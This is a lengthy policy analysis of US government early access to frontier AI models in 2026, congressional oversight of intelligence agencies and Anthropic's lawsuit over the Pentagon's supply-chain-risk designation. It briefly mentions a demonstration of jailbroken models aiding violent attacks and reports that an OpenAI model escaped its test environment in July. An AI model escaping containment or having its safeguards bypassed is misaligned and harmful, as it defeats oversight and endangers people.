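On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light" for a broad launch. The public therefore waited 12 days longer than the partners for permission to use the model, well short of the 30 days in the order. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, sees this as government approval in practice. David Sacks objected from the other side of politics. He argued that favouring innovation was the way to win the race with other countries and wrote that "we deviate from that strategy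 at our peril", according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). His concern was competition with China, and he didn't raise the risk of officials using the models against domestic rivals.

### Gold Eagle and the White House denial

On July 14 Cairncross announced that a programme called Gold Eagle had started earlier that month. The Treasury, Homeland Security and Defense departments had set it up in consultation with AI companies, according to the South Korean newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun. Gold Eagle matches the clearinghouse for software flaws that the June order called for. Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute was helping to build the platform. Developers could volunteer their models for early evaluation.

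Three days later CNBC described a much more powerful programme in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). Two people familiar with the matter said the administration was dictating which companies and other bodies could use the newest models. One person said Gold Eagle would put the White House in charge of approving companies for access. One source said future releases would require explicit government approval of the partners, which left the future of Glasswing and of Daybreak, OpenAI's similar programme, in doubt.

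The White House denied this. An official told CNBC that the administration does not provide approvals for private companies' AI releases, and that any testing or meetings with government experts are voluntary. Pointing to the June executive order, the official said decisions on the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies". The official also said the administration was working with all of America's leading AI developers to make the technology more secure without stifling innovation.

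Some of the evidence supports the denial. The order creates no licence, and OpenAI described the GPT-5.6 arrangement as its response to a request. Anthropic chose its original partners itself. CNBC's claim about partner lists rests on anonymous sources, and its most specific part concerned future releases. Constantin (2026) went further in The Next Web article *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, saying that the partner lists already needed approval.

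The denial is less convincing about the companies' freedom to refuse. Anthropic had turned down a request to pause its release in June, and the government had responded with export controls. OpenAI received its request while those controls were still in force. It could legally have refused, but it had just seen what could happen to a company that did. Officials could therefore strongly influence the partner lists without a formal power to approve them.

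A trusted-partner programme existed by September. According to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist*, companies were competing for places in it to get models before the public did, and people outside the administration were confused about how it worked.

### Britain's place in the queue

Britain's AI Security Institute routinely tests leading models before release, by agreement with their developers. In September Politico reported that Cairncross's office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with the institute until the American government had tested them. According to Mint, a senior American official said the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure first, and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

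Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, had acknowledged in a letter to a British parliamentary committee that month that the institute did not have Anthropic's latest model, Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic said was available only to some American organisations. But he also wrote that the institute still had pre-release access to some of the world's most capable models and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. This is compatible with the request if American testers had already finished with Astra, and it shows that the request did not shut Britain out of every new model.

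The request matters to Americans outside the executive branch because the British institute publishes some of its findings. After CAISI stopped issuing reports in June, the institute was one of the few official bodies that could tell a congressional office or a campaign what new American models could do. Making the institute wait for a model would have delayed that information, and refusing to supply the model would have left them without it.

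The administration soon relented, according to the British government. On October 12 Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute would keep its access to the most powerful models before release. Reuters relayed the Telegraph's account of the change the same day in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026). Narayan had lobbied for the change, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, and he said a recent summit with King Charles III had helped secure it. When a reporter asked whether the arrangement would last, he replied that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

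### Was the government first, and was it alone?

The table sets out the record for each model. "Commerce" means the Commerce Department.

| Model | Dates in 2026 | Who had it | Who did not | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | From April 7 | About 50 organisations at first, including the NSA; about 150 more from June | CISA until about June 10; the public | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | June 12 to 26 | Possibly parts of the NSA | Anthropic's commercial customers | Commerce barred foreigners; Anthropic then suspended everyone |
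| Claude Mythos 5 | From June 26 | Selected American companies and agencies | Foreign organisations at first; the public | Commerce |
| Claude Fable 5 | From July 1 | Users worldwide | No general exclusion | Commerce lifted its controls; Anthropic restored access |
| GPT-5.6 | June 26 to about July 8 | A small group of partners | The public | OpenAI, at the government's request |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September | A set of American organisations | Britain's AI Security Institute | Anthropic, apparently following a White House request |
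| GPT-6 Astra | Before its release | Testers including Britain's AI Security Institute | The public | OpenAI |

Except possibly for two weeks in June, the government did not have anything close to exclusive access in any of these cases. Private companies had Mythos Preview alongside the NSA, and the group that regained access to Mythos 5 on June 26 included both companies and agencies.

Foreign governments also had powerful cyber models by the end of the year. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reports that the company had provided them to NATO, the European Union's cyber agency and national agencies in France, Germany and Poland. Poland's national cyber response team used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in a network equipment maker's software, and the maker then released fixes. This is OpenAI's account of its own products, and it does not show that these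 users got the newest models as early as the NSA did. But it is strong evidence against an American monopoly on AI that can find such flaws.

Most people were still excluded from the strongest models. None of Glasswing's named launch partners was a political party, a court or a congressional office, though most of the partner list was secret. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists the commitments in the September accord, and none of them gives Congress, the courts or political parties a right to early access.

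The evidence supports a narrower claim than "first and exclusive" access. The NSA was in the privileged group from the beginning, and by the summer the executive branch could influence who joined it. For a party worried about its email, it is some comfort that Cisco and JPMorganChase also had access, because those companies want flaws repaired and can report them. That doesn't help if the NSA finds a flaw the others miss, or if the party is slow to install the repair.

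### The developer's head start

Staff at an AI company can use a new model as soon as training finishes, while engineers are still teaching it to refuse harmful requests and making it cheaper to run. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by veterans of Trump's first administration, calls these internal systems "undisclosed models". Its paper *Under the Radar* estimates that they were about two months ahead of the best public models in early 2026. OpenAI, for example, announced its o3 model in December 2024 and released it four months later.

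The institute regards this as a loophole in government policy. The executive order's 30 days of access apply to models that a developer plans to give to outsiders, so they don't cover a stronger model kept for the company's own staff. The June export controls were similarly limited. They named Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and the institute cites reports that a successor to Mythos finished training later that month and wasn't covered. If so, foreign employees could legally have used the better model while the government barred them from the weaker one.

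Its main worry is theft. A foreign state that stole an undisclosed model could have better tools for attack than the American government had for defence, and officials might not even know that the model existed. The institute proposes three possible remedies:

- **Voluntary access:** officials would interpret the existing framework as covering any internal model that matches or beats the company's best on the classified benchmark.
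- **Compulsory access:** the president would require leading companies to submit such models to agencies including the NSA and the Treasury as soon as they reached that level.
- **Regular reports:** companies would tell the government, perhaps monthly, about their internal models' test scores, the computing power they use and any security weaknesses.

The two forms of access would lengthen the government's lead over its domestic rivals. Agencies could get a model months before the public, and might get some that the company never releases. Compulsory access would also take away the developer's right to refuse. The institute does not discuss whether officials might misuse what they receive.

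Regular reports would increase that risk much less. Officials would learn from them that a dangerous model existed and how well the company was protecting it, which would address most of the institute's worry about theft. They could not use the test scores they received to break into a rival's email. But the reports would not let agencies search their own systems with the new model, and the institute thinks the government probably needs access as well as information. Its case for access is strongest for the staff who repair government networks. They could use a model early under conditions that kept it from the NSA's hackers, but none of the three proposals includes such a condition.

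## What Congress could see and use

The House and Senate intelligence committees have a stronger legal right than anyone else outside the executive branch to learn what the NSA does with a frontier model. But that right does not let them use or test the model. Congress also wrote the rules long before anyone had to decide whether trying out new software counts as an intelligence activity.

### What the agencies must tell the committees

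The National Security Act requires the president to ensure that the two congressional intelligence committees are kept "fully and currently informed" of American intelligence activities, including significant planned ones (50 U.S.C. 3091, official text on govinfo). The president does not need the committees' approval but must promptly report any illegal intelligence activity, according to OpenJurist's *50 USC 413*, which carries the provision under its old number.

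The next section, 3092, puts a similar duty on the heads of agencies. They must keep the committees informed of everything except covert action, which has separate rules, and must supply material that the committees request. According to Counsel Stack's *50 U.S.C. § 3092*, they owe this duty only as far as it is consistent with "due regard" for protecting sensitive sources and methods and "other exceptionally sensitive matters". An agency can use those words to limit how many people hear about a programme, or how much detail they get. But it can't refuse to inform the committees on the ground that telling them would itself be a leak, because section 3091 rules out that argument, as PolicyRisk's *Title 50, §3091* explains.

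A covert action is an operation meant to influence conditions abroad without revealing the government's role. Under section 3093, the president must approve each one in writing and report it to the committees, normally before it begins. Since 1980 he has been able to limit advance notice to the Gang of Eight, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications* (2013). He must first decide that the limit is essential because of "extraordinary circumstances affecting U.S. vital interests" (summary in beSpacific's *CRS*). Since Congress tightened the exception in 2010, he has also had to give written reasons, tell the other committee members in general terms that he has approved an action, and reconsider the limit within 180 days.

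Testing an American company's model does not influence conditions abroad, and the legal definition of covert action excludes operations whose main purpose is to gather intelligence. The NSA therefore could not properly invoke the Gang of Eight exception for its tests, or for using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. But presidents have limited notice in doubtful cases before. In 2009 the newsletter Secrecy News noted that Dennis Blair, then Director of National Intelligence, had told senators that the NSA's Terrorist Surveillance Program was not a covert action and that briefings on it should not have been limited to the Gang of Eight.

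Section 3093 also forbids covert action intended to influence American political processes, public opinion or the media. A secret intelligence campaign that used AI to sway American voters would be illegal even if all eight leaders knew about it.

### Who in Congress may read the answer

Members of Congress get access to classified information through their office and don't need security clearances, but they don't all get the same access. The intelligence committees keep their classified files in secure rooms, and a representative who isn't on the House committee needs its permission to read its files. The need-to-know rule also limits what officials will share with other committees. For example, the NSA could tell a senator who oversees the Commerce Department's testers that her committee has no need to see the NSA's results.

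Congressional staff need security clearances, and executive agencies carry out the background checks. The intelligence committees' staff have high clearances, but aides in members' personal offices have much less access. In the House, these aides have generally been unable to get the special clearance that covers much of the NSA's work. An aide who could explain to a member how Mythos finds software flaws might still not be allowed to read the NSA's assessment of it.

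Several committees share responsibility for the agencies that the June order brought together.

| Committees | What they oversee |
|---|---|
| House and Senate Intelligence | The NSA's foreign intelligence work |
| House and Senate Armed Services | The NSA as part of the Defense Department, and Cyber Command |
| House and Senate Judiciary | The law on electronic surveillance |
| House Homeland Security; Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs | CISA |
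| House Science; Senate Commerce | NIST and CAISSI, the civilian testing centre |
| House and Senate Appropriations | The budgets of all these agencies |

This arrangement gives an agency several places to make its case and lets it tell one committee that a question belongs to another. For example, if Cyber Command used a model in a sensitive operation against a foreign network, the Defense Department would normally have to notify the armed services committees in writing within 48 hours. If the NSA used the same model to copy files from that network, it would report to the intelligence committees instead, with no fixed deadline.

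### Does a new model trigger the duty?

The law does not mention AI, and section 3091 specifies only that "intelligence activities" include covert action and financial intelligence. Whether an agency must tell the committees about a model therefore depends on what the agency does with it.

The reporting duty applies least clearly to testing. The NSA also protects sensitive government networks, and its lawyers could argue that measuring a model's hacking ability is part of that job and not intelligence. The committees could reply that the tester is an intelligence agency and that the duty, as worded in OpenJurist's *50 USC 413a*, extends to activities carried out for or on behalf of any department. Even if the committees won, the NSA might satisfy the duty with a yearly briefing on the whole programme that never mentions a particular model.

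Using a model to spy on a foreign government is clearly an intelligence activity. But an agency normally reports the operation, not the software, so an analyst who changes tools does not necessarily start a new activity. The committees could know for years that the NSA was reading a foreign ministry's mail without hearing that a new model let it read fifty ministries' mail with the same staff. Agency leaders are the first to judge whether such a change is significant enough to report.

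Using a model to break into an American opponent's email would be illegal, so the president would have to report it promptly to the congressional intelligence committees. This does little good if he ordered the break-in. The committees are more likely to hear from an employee who notices the problem and is willing to file a written complaint with an inspector general, an internal watchdog who can send urgent complaints on to them. In 2019 the acting Director of National Intelligence at first withheld such a complaint about Trump's telephone call with Ukraine's president, and the committees received it only after weeks of public pressure.

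Without waiting to be told, the committees could ask the NSA for a list of every unreleased model it has run, with the dates and purposes. The duty to supply requested material would give them a strong claim to an answer. They may already have asked. Most of their work is secret, so they could know about these models without having said so publicly.

The leaders of the intelligence committees, who are best placed to ask how the NSA uses its models, have also publicly worried more about the agencies falling behind than about misuse. In *Warner Statement on Trump’s AI Executive Order* (2026), Mark Warner of Virginia, the Senate committee's senior Democrat, called the June order a "rehash" of earlier proposals, including some in the last three intelligence authorisation bills that his committee had passed. Himes, his House counterpart, also wanted the agencies to have early access. Both are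 in the opposition, so their support for early access makes a partisan plot look less likely.

### The auditor's limits

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) can audit most federal programmes and can go to court when an agency withholds records. It can't sue for records on activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. The Justice Department has long argued that reviewing intelligence activities is the intelligence committees' job, not GAO's. After Congress pressed for GAO access in 2010, the Director of National Intelligence told agencies to cooperate with GAO but let them withhold information about core work such as collection operations.

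Congress is partly responsible for the limits on what it can see. In 2008 GAO's head, David Walker, told senators that his office still had space at the NSA but did not use it, because Congress was not requesting audits there.

The June order gives GAO no role, as Hickok notes, but a committee can request an audit anyway. GAO would have a good claim to examine the Treasury's clearinghouse for software flaws, CISA's seven-week wait for Mythos and the selection of trusted partners. The framework itself is unclassified. GAO would find it much harder to learn how the NSA's own hackers used a model, which is what an opposition party would most want to know.

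### Briefings and a demonstration

Most of what Congress publicly learned about the new models in the spring of 2026 came from the companies. In April, Anthropic and OpenAI held separate classified briefings for staff of the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*. The briefings covered a White House memo on Chinese efforts to copy American AI and what the models meant for critical infrastructure. OpenAI said it had briefed several other committees in both chambers the same week.

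At another session, members saw how jailbroken models, whose safeguards users have bypassed, could help someone carry out a school shooting or a bombing. Andy Ogles, a Tennessee Republican who chairs the committee's cybersecurity panel, said most of the material was "readily off the shelf" and that Congress was "light years behind". The session increased members' interest in regulation, but it covered tools available to anyone rather than a capability only the government had.

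On May 13 Anthropic gave the committee a closed-door live demonstration of Mythos. CyberScoop's *Closed briefing sets stage for House hearing on Anthropic’s Mythos* reported that members could watch the model find and reason about software flaws. Ogles missed it, as did Bennie Thompson, the committee's top Democrat, and Delia Ramirez, the top Democrat on Ogles's panel. Ramirez's office said staff would tell her what happened. Committee Democrats asked for a further, classified briefing.

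According to one person who attended, members who oversee CISA asked Anthropic whether the federal government was using Mythos and where CISA stood. Anthropic, a private company, could tell them who had an account, but it may not have known what the NSA did with the results.

In a briefing, legislators hear what somebody else has found and chosen to describe. A demonstration is better evidence that a model works, but the company picks the task and the software, and the audience can't tell whether the model would do as well on a harder problem. If legislators had access to the model, their own technicians could use it to look for flaws in the House's email system, compare the results with the company's claims and fix what it found. They could also run the same test with the public and restricted versions to get a rough measure of the government's advantage.

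No public record shows that any congressional office had that kind of access to Mythos in 2026. Staff use commercial assistants for ordinary work such as drafting letters and summarising bills. Speaker Mike Johnson announced in September 2025 that House staff would get Microsoft's Copilot, and the Senate has allowed ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot, with limits on the information that staff may enter. These products come with the public safeguards, so staff can learn little from them about what a version without safeguards can do.

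### Letters and missing answers

On the day of the demonstration, 35 House members from both parties wrote to Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Their letter, published by Rep. Latta's office (2026), asked him to plan for the many software flaws that models like Mythos were finding. They wanted CISA to lead the repair work and the Commerce Department's testing centre to help evaluate models. They also asked for clear criteria for access and a way to brief Congress promptly when new capabilities affected national security. They asked Cairncross to brief their staff within 30 days and reply in writing within 45.

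Trump signed his order less than three weeks later. It included a clearinghouse for software flaws and early access for chosen defenders, both close to what the members had requested. But it put the Treasury in charge of the clearinghouse and the NSA in charge of the benchmark, and it did not create the mechanism for briefing Congress. Axios' *Lawmakers press White House to act on AI cyber threats* noted that the White House had been considering executive action before the letter arrived, so the members can't take full credit for the provisions that resembled their requests.

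The most detailed questions came on August 3 from five Democratic senators: Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly. In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Sen. Gillibrand's office, 2026), they asked the administration nine questions and gave it 30 days to answer. They asked what standards and legal authority applied to restricting a model, what role each agency played, including the NSA, and how a company could appeal. They also asked whether officials had pressed companies to modify models and how the government recorded such requests. They would accept part of the answer in a classified annex.

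The senators reminded the administration that when it uses powers delegated by Congress, such as export controls, it must keep Congress "fully apprised". Warner is vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, and Gillibrand also sits on it (Sen. Warner's office, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). If their committee had received a full account of the review process, the two could not have repeated it in public, so the letter may have been an attempt to get an answer they could discuss. Still, the senators asked nine questions, none of them about what agencies did with a model while they had it. They were mainly worried that unpredictable restrictions would send customers to Chinese models.

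The next day the White House briefed AI companies on the framework, as Fortune (2026) reported. On September 9 a coalition of 28 organisations, from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the liberal Public Citizen, wrote to Trump that policymakers needed full access to the framework because Congress was working on its own AI rules. The coalition sent copies of the letter to the party leaders of both chambers (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

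The senators' deadline had passed by then. No reply from the administration appears to be public. On September 14 Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, called for a classified briefing for all senators on the testing of models, technology exports to China and defence against AI-enabled attacks, including attacks on election systems. His statement gave no date for the briefing, according to *Schumer seeks classified Senate briefing on AI risks and China* (2026). As a member of the Gang of Eight, Schumer would have been among the first in Congress to hear from officials about a highly sensitive programme. But that procedure would not have given the other 96 senators and 431 representatives anything to vote on.

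Just before the House left for a recess that would last through the midterm elections, ten members also wrote to their leaders asking them to take up AI legislation immediately (FedScoop, *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*). On October 6, two Democratic senators wrote to ask about industry's influence on the framework, which was still unpublished (Gold 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*). A week later, it was still unclear who had access to it (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

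Some Republicans also pressed the White House for more AI oversight. *Republican presses White House for more AI oversight* (Gold, 2026) reports that Todd Young of Indiana asked for formal talks between the National Security Council and AI developers. *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach* (Senate Commerce Committee) describes a letter to Clayton and Kratsios from Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat. They asked for stronger testing at CAISSI, the Energy Department and the national laboratories, all of which work for the executive branch, and for qualified outside testers.

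Letters were the opposition's main tool because Republicans controlled both chambers and decided which hearings to hold and which subpoenas to issue. In June, for example, Elizabeth Warren, the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, had to ask its chairman for a hearing with Bessent and Lutnick (Senate Banking Committee, 2026), so an official who ignored her letter risked little.

### After the midterm elections

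That will change in January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won the House with at least 259 seats to 173 and the Senate by 56 to 44. Their committee chairs will be able to call officials to testify and demand documents. The administration can still resist a subpoena in court for months, longer than most leads a frontier model gave anyone in 2026.

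Congress has not decided which committee will question the agencies about AI. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker, did not rule out a special House panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against it to protect their own jurisdiction. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen supported a joint committee on AI but lost the leadership election to Schumer, who had not taken a position on the idea. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (December 4, 2026) reported that lawmakers had not agreed on the main provisions of a bill or decided whether to create a new Senate committee. A committee with access to both the NSA's files and the civilian testers' results could track a model from one agency to another, which no existing committee can easily do.

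A new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House will bring in developers, independent experts and officials to brief members. Seven of its 26 founding members are Republicans (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*). The caucus may help members understand what they hear, but it can't issue subpoenas and has no special right to classified information.

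The first hearings covered a different subject. In early December both chambers questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about an alleged affair with a suspected Chinese intelligence asset and the possible diversion of chips to China. Democrats and outside groups also want to examine federal agencies' use of AI surveillance tools, according to Lau and colleagues. That inquiry would come closest to examining whether the government used its advantage at home.

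### What the bills would change

Three bills on frontier AI were circulating by December: Schiff's MONITOR Act, Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, and a draft SAFE AI Act from Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and the Republican Celeste Maloy. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*. They consider SAFE the strongest because it would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them, even internally.

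That judgement is about safety, and the ranking is different for the balance between the branches of government. SAFE would close the America First Policy Institute's loophole for internal models, but it would give the executive branch much earlier access than the 30 days in Trump's order. MONITOR and FRONTIER would have independent organisations do the testing, so people outside the government would also know the results. But MONITOR would require the government's approval before a release, which would give officials a lawful way to keep a model from everybody else while they decided. Moving the work from the NSA to a civilian regulator would put more distance between the testers and the government's hackers, though the commerce secretary also serves the president.

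Two other proposals would give Congress more information. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders and the relevant committees after it receives a report of a serious incident, according to De Mooy. That would help when a model escapes its test environment, as OpenAI's did in July. It would be much less likely to reveal that an official had used an obedient model for an improper purpose, because the developer and the agency might not consider that an incident. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would require transparency from developers, independent audits and security testing. Members could read published audits without a clearance, which makes the bill useful to the offices that the intelligence rules serve worst. But the bill covers what companies build, and it would not show Congress how the government uses AI.

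The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls for any restriction on a model to come with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. It gives a hypothetical example in which the administration, under secret rules, could make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out its Democratic counterpart. Nobody has reported such a case. Sending the partner list to the leaders of both parties would be a simple way to detect this kind of favoritism without revealing any software flaws.

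The annual defence and intelligence authorisation bills are the most likely vehicle for a narrow rule, because Congress usually passes them. In November members of both parties were trying to add limits on chip sales to China to the 2027 defence bill, and both House leaders supported this. Neither those limits nor most safety clauses would give Congress access to models. The committees lack a requirement that agencies report each unreleased model they obtain, the date, the version, who used it and for what. Trump would have to sign any such bill or Congress would have to override his veto, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) predicts that divided government will make the scope and timing of any AI law uncertain.

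### Testers who work for Congress

Congress could hire its own testers, and has done something similar before. Its Office of Technology Assessment studied scientific questions for both parties from 1972 to 1995, though it did not operate secret technology, and the joint committee that oversaw atomic energy had its own staff with security clearances. A new unit could be part of the Government Accountability Office, which already employs scientists and engineers, and report to the leaders of both parties at the same time. Senator Jay Rockefeller complained in 2003 that he could not consult his staff about a secret NSA programme, and this is the best argument for such a unit. A senator briefed alone on a model in a secure room can't judge whether the briefer has left out something important.

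A congressional unit need not cost much. CAISSI tests frontier models on $10 million a year, about half what Congress was spending on the Office of Technology Assessment when it closed that office to save money. But CAISSI's difficulties show that $10 million pays for limited work. A congressional unit would compete with AI companies for the same people, and it could probably check a few of the NSA's claims but not repeat all its tests.

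Leaks are a more serious objection. Members talk to reporters, and the Constitution protects them from prosecution for what they say in congressional debate. Every additional user also adds some risk, and the House letter of May 13 cited reports that unauthorised people had got into Mythos through a contractor's system. But Congress would not need the model's weights. Its testers could use an account on the developer's servers, as private partners can, with the developer logging each request. The dangerous material would be a list of unrepaired flaws, which the unit could hold under the same rules as the intelligence committees' files.

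The separation of powers limits what a congressional testing unit could do. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983) the Supreme Court held that one chamber can't overturn an executive decision by its own vote. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) it held that Congress can't give the execution of a law to an officer whom Congress can remove. Congress would therefore have to pass a new law to override a decision on a model. Its testers could inform the people who write laws and budgets, but they could not choose trusted partners or approve releases. A president might still object to legislators running their own tests on a model that the NSA had designated, but it would be hard to argue that Congress may not study a commercial product with the seller's consent.

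A developer's consent may be the quickest route. Anthropic showed Mythos to a House committee without a statute, and nothing in Executive Order 14409 prevents a developer from giving the House and Senate security offices an account for defensive work. But the developer would have to agree while the White House was influencing its partner list. The account would also protect only official systems. Campaigns and party committees run separate networks, so the opposition's election staff would still have to wait for the public release.

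## What the courts could review: Anthropic against the Defense Department

Federal courts can review an agency's conduct only after somebody sues, whereas Congress can question the agency at any time. The person suing must present evidence that they were personally harmed. Anthropic could do so in 2026, when it sued the Defense Department, which the Trump administration also calls the Department of War, after a dispute over how the government could use its models. One court ruled for the company and another for the department.

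### The dispute over two restrictions

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. From March 2025 the Defense Department had access to Claude Gov, a version for national security work, on looser terms than the public. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, those terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

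Anthropic could not technically enforce these limits, because it could not see what officials typed into Claude, or alter or shut down a model once the department was running it. Americans' protection against surveillance with Claude therefore depended on the department keeping its word and on any refusals Anthropic had trained into the model before delivery.

In autumn 2025 the department asked for a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. He also argued that AI made possible new kinds of surveillance of Americans that existing law was not written to address. If he was right, a promise to stay within the law would do little to protect Americans from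 that surveillance.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026 and gave him three days to accept. Hegseth said he would otherwise designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whose products might let somebody sabotage military systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. He called the company's concerns "understandable" but said other suppliers had never raised them. Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26.

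### The order of February 27 and the two designations

The next afternoon Trump posted on Truth Social that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for departments such as Defense. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation on X and added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Agencies began to comply the same day. The State Department told staff to cancel everything with Anthropic, and the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's purchasing agency, suspended the company's models.

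On March 3 Hegseth signed formal designations under two laws with similar purposes, 10 U.S.C. 3252 and 41 U.S.C. 4713. On March 9 Anthropic challenged the section 4713 designation in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, and brought the rest of its case in a federal trial court in San Francisco.

The early rulings differed. On March 26 Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's announcement and the section 3252 designation. On April 8 the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the military got AI during a war.

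### The California ruling

In her final ruling, on August 27, Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for speech protected by the First Amendment. Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from continuing to speak, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. Much of the evidence on the last point came from Trump, who had called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company", and Hegseth, who had accused it of "arrogance". Michael had also written in his four-page memorandum, the only analysis behind the designation, that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was becoming hostile in the press.

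The government then had to prove that it would have done the same without the public criticism, and Lin found that it had not proved this. The two restrictions had been in force for two years, during which the department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act implied that Claude was essential rather than dangerous. The day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

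Lin also found that the government had denied Anthropic due process by punishing it without notice or a chance to reply. A reply would have helped, because Michael's memorandum rested on a technical mistake. He feared that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. After Anthropic's staff explained under oath that it could not, the department dropped that claim and argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version.

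Section 3252 defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a national security system. Lin read this as covering secret acts, not a supplier's open insistence on contract terms. She also found that Hegseth had skipped the law's safeguards. He had to consider less drastic measures and explain to congressional committees why they would not work, but his six identical letters to the committees contained no such explanation. The department's own rules called for the under secretary for intelligence to write a risk assessment, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating the contract.

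Lin accepted that judges should defer to the government on national security, but she wrote that invoking it is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". At a hearing, a government lawyer had been reluctant to say whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would be unconstitutional. Lin rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she left the department free to choose another supplier by lawful means.

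### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

On September 25 the D.C. Circuit ruled against Anthropic by two votes to one. Section 4713 is broader than section 3252 because it covers the risk that "any person", not just an adversary, may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that Anthropic manipulated Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

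Under this reading, the supplier's motive does not matter. The majority had "no reason to doubt" the company's noble intentions and "no quarrel" with the conclusions of the California case, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority also rejected Anthropic's free speech and due process claims. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a supplier that honestly and openly enforces limits on its product is not the kind of risk the law covers, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

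Lin asked whether Anthropic could interfere with Claude after delivery, which it could not, while the appeals court asked what Anthropic had built into Claude beforehand. The appeals court's question matters more for the risk of domestic misuse, because a model that refuses to help with mass surveillance of Americans can be a safeguard even when nobody outside the department can see what officials ask it to do. The majority's reading lets the department treat that safeguard as a reason to drop the supplier. This does not make illegal surveillance legal, but it gives developers a reason to leave such refusals out.

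Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit, defends the department's position. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he argues that Lin's decision gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a key supplier reserves control over lawful uses. A commander does need to know that a tool will work. That need supports changing suppliers, which Lin allowed, but not Hegseth's boycott, which the government conceded had no legal basis.

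On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government had appealed Lin's March injunction, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. In the meantime, the Defense Department can remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in defence work, but other agencies can keep buying it.

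By May 1, while the case was still going on, the department had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other companies on classified systems, according to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. A developer that refuses to support a particular use can therefore do little to stop it if its competitors are willing to support it.

### What Anthropic had that a citizen might lack

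Anthropic was unusually well placed to sue. The president had named it in a public post, and it could estimate its losses at billions of dollars in 2026. The law also required the department to produce the documents behind its decision. The government filed all of them on the public docket, so secrecy never became an obstacle.

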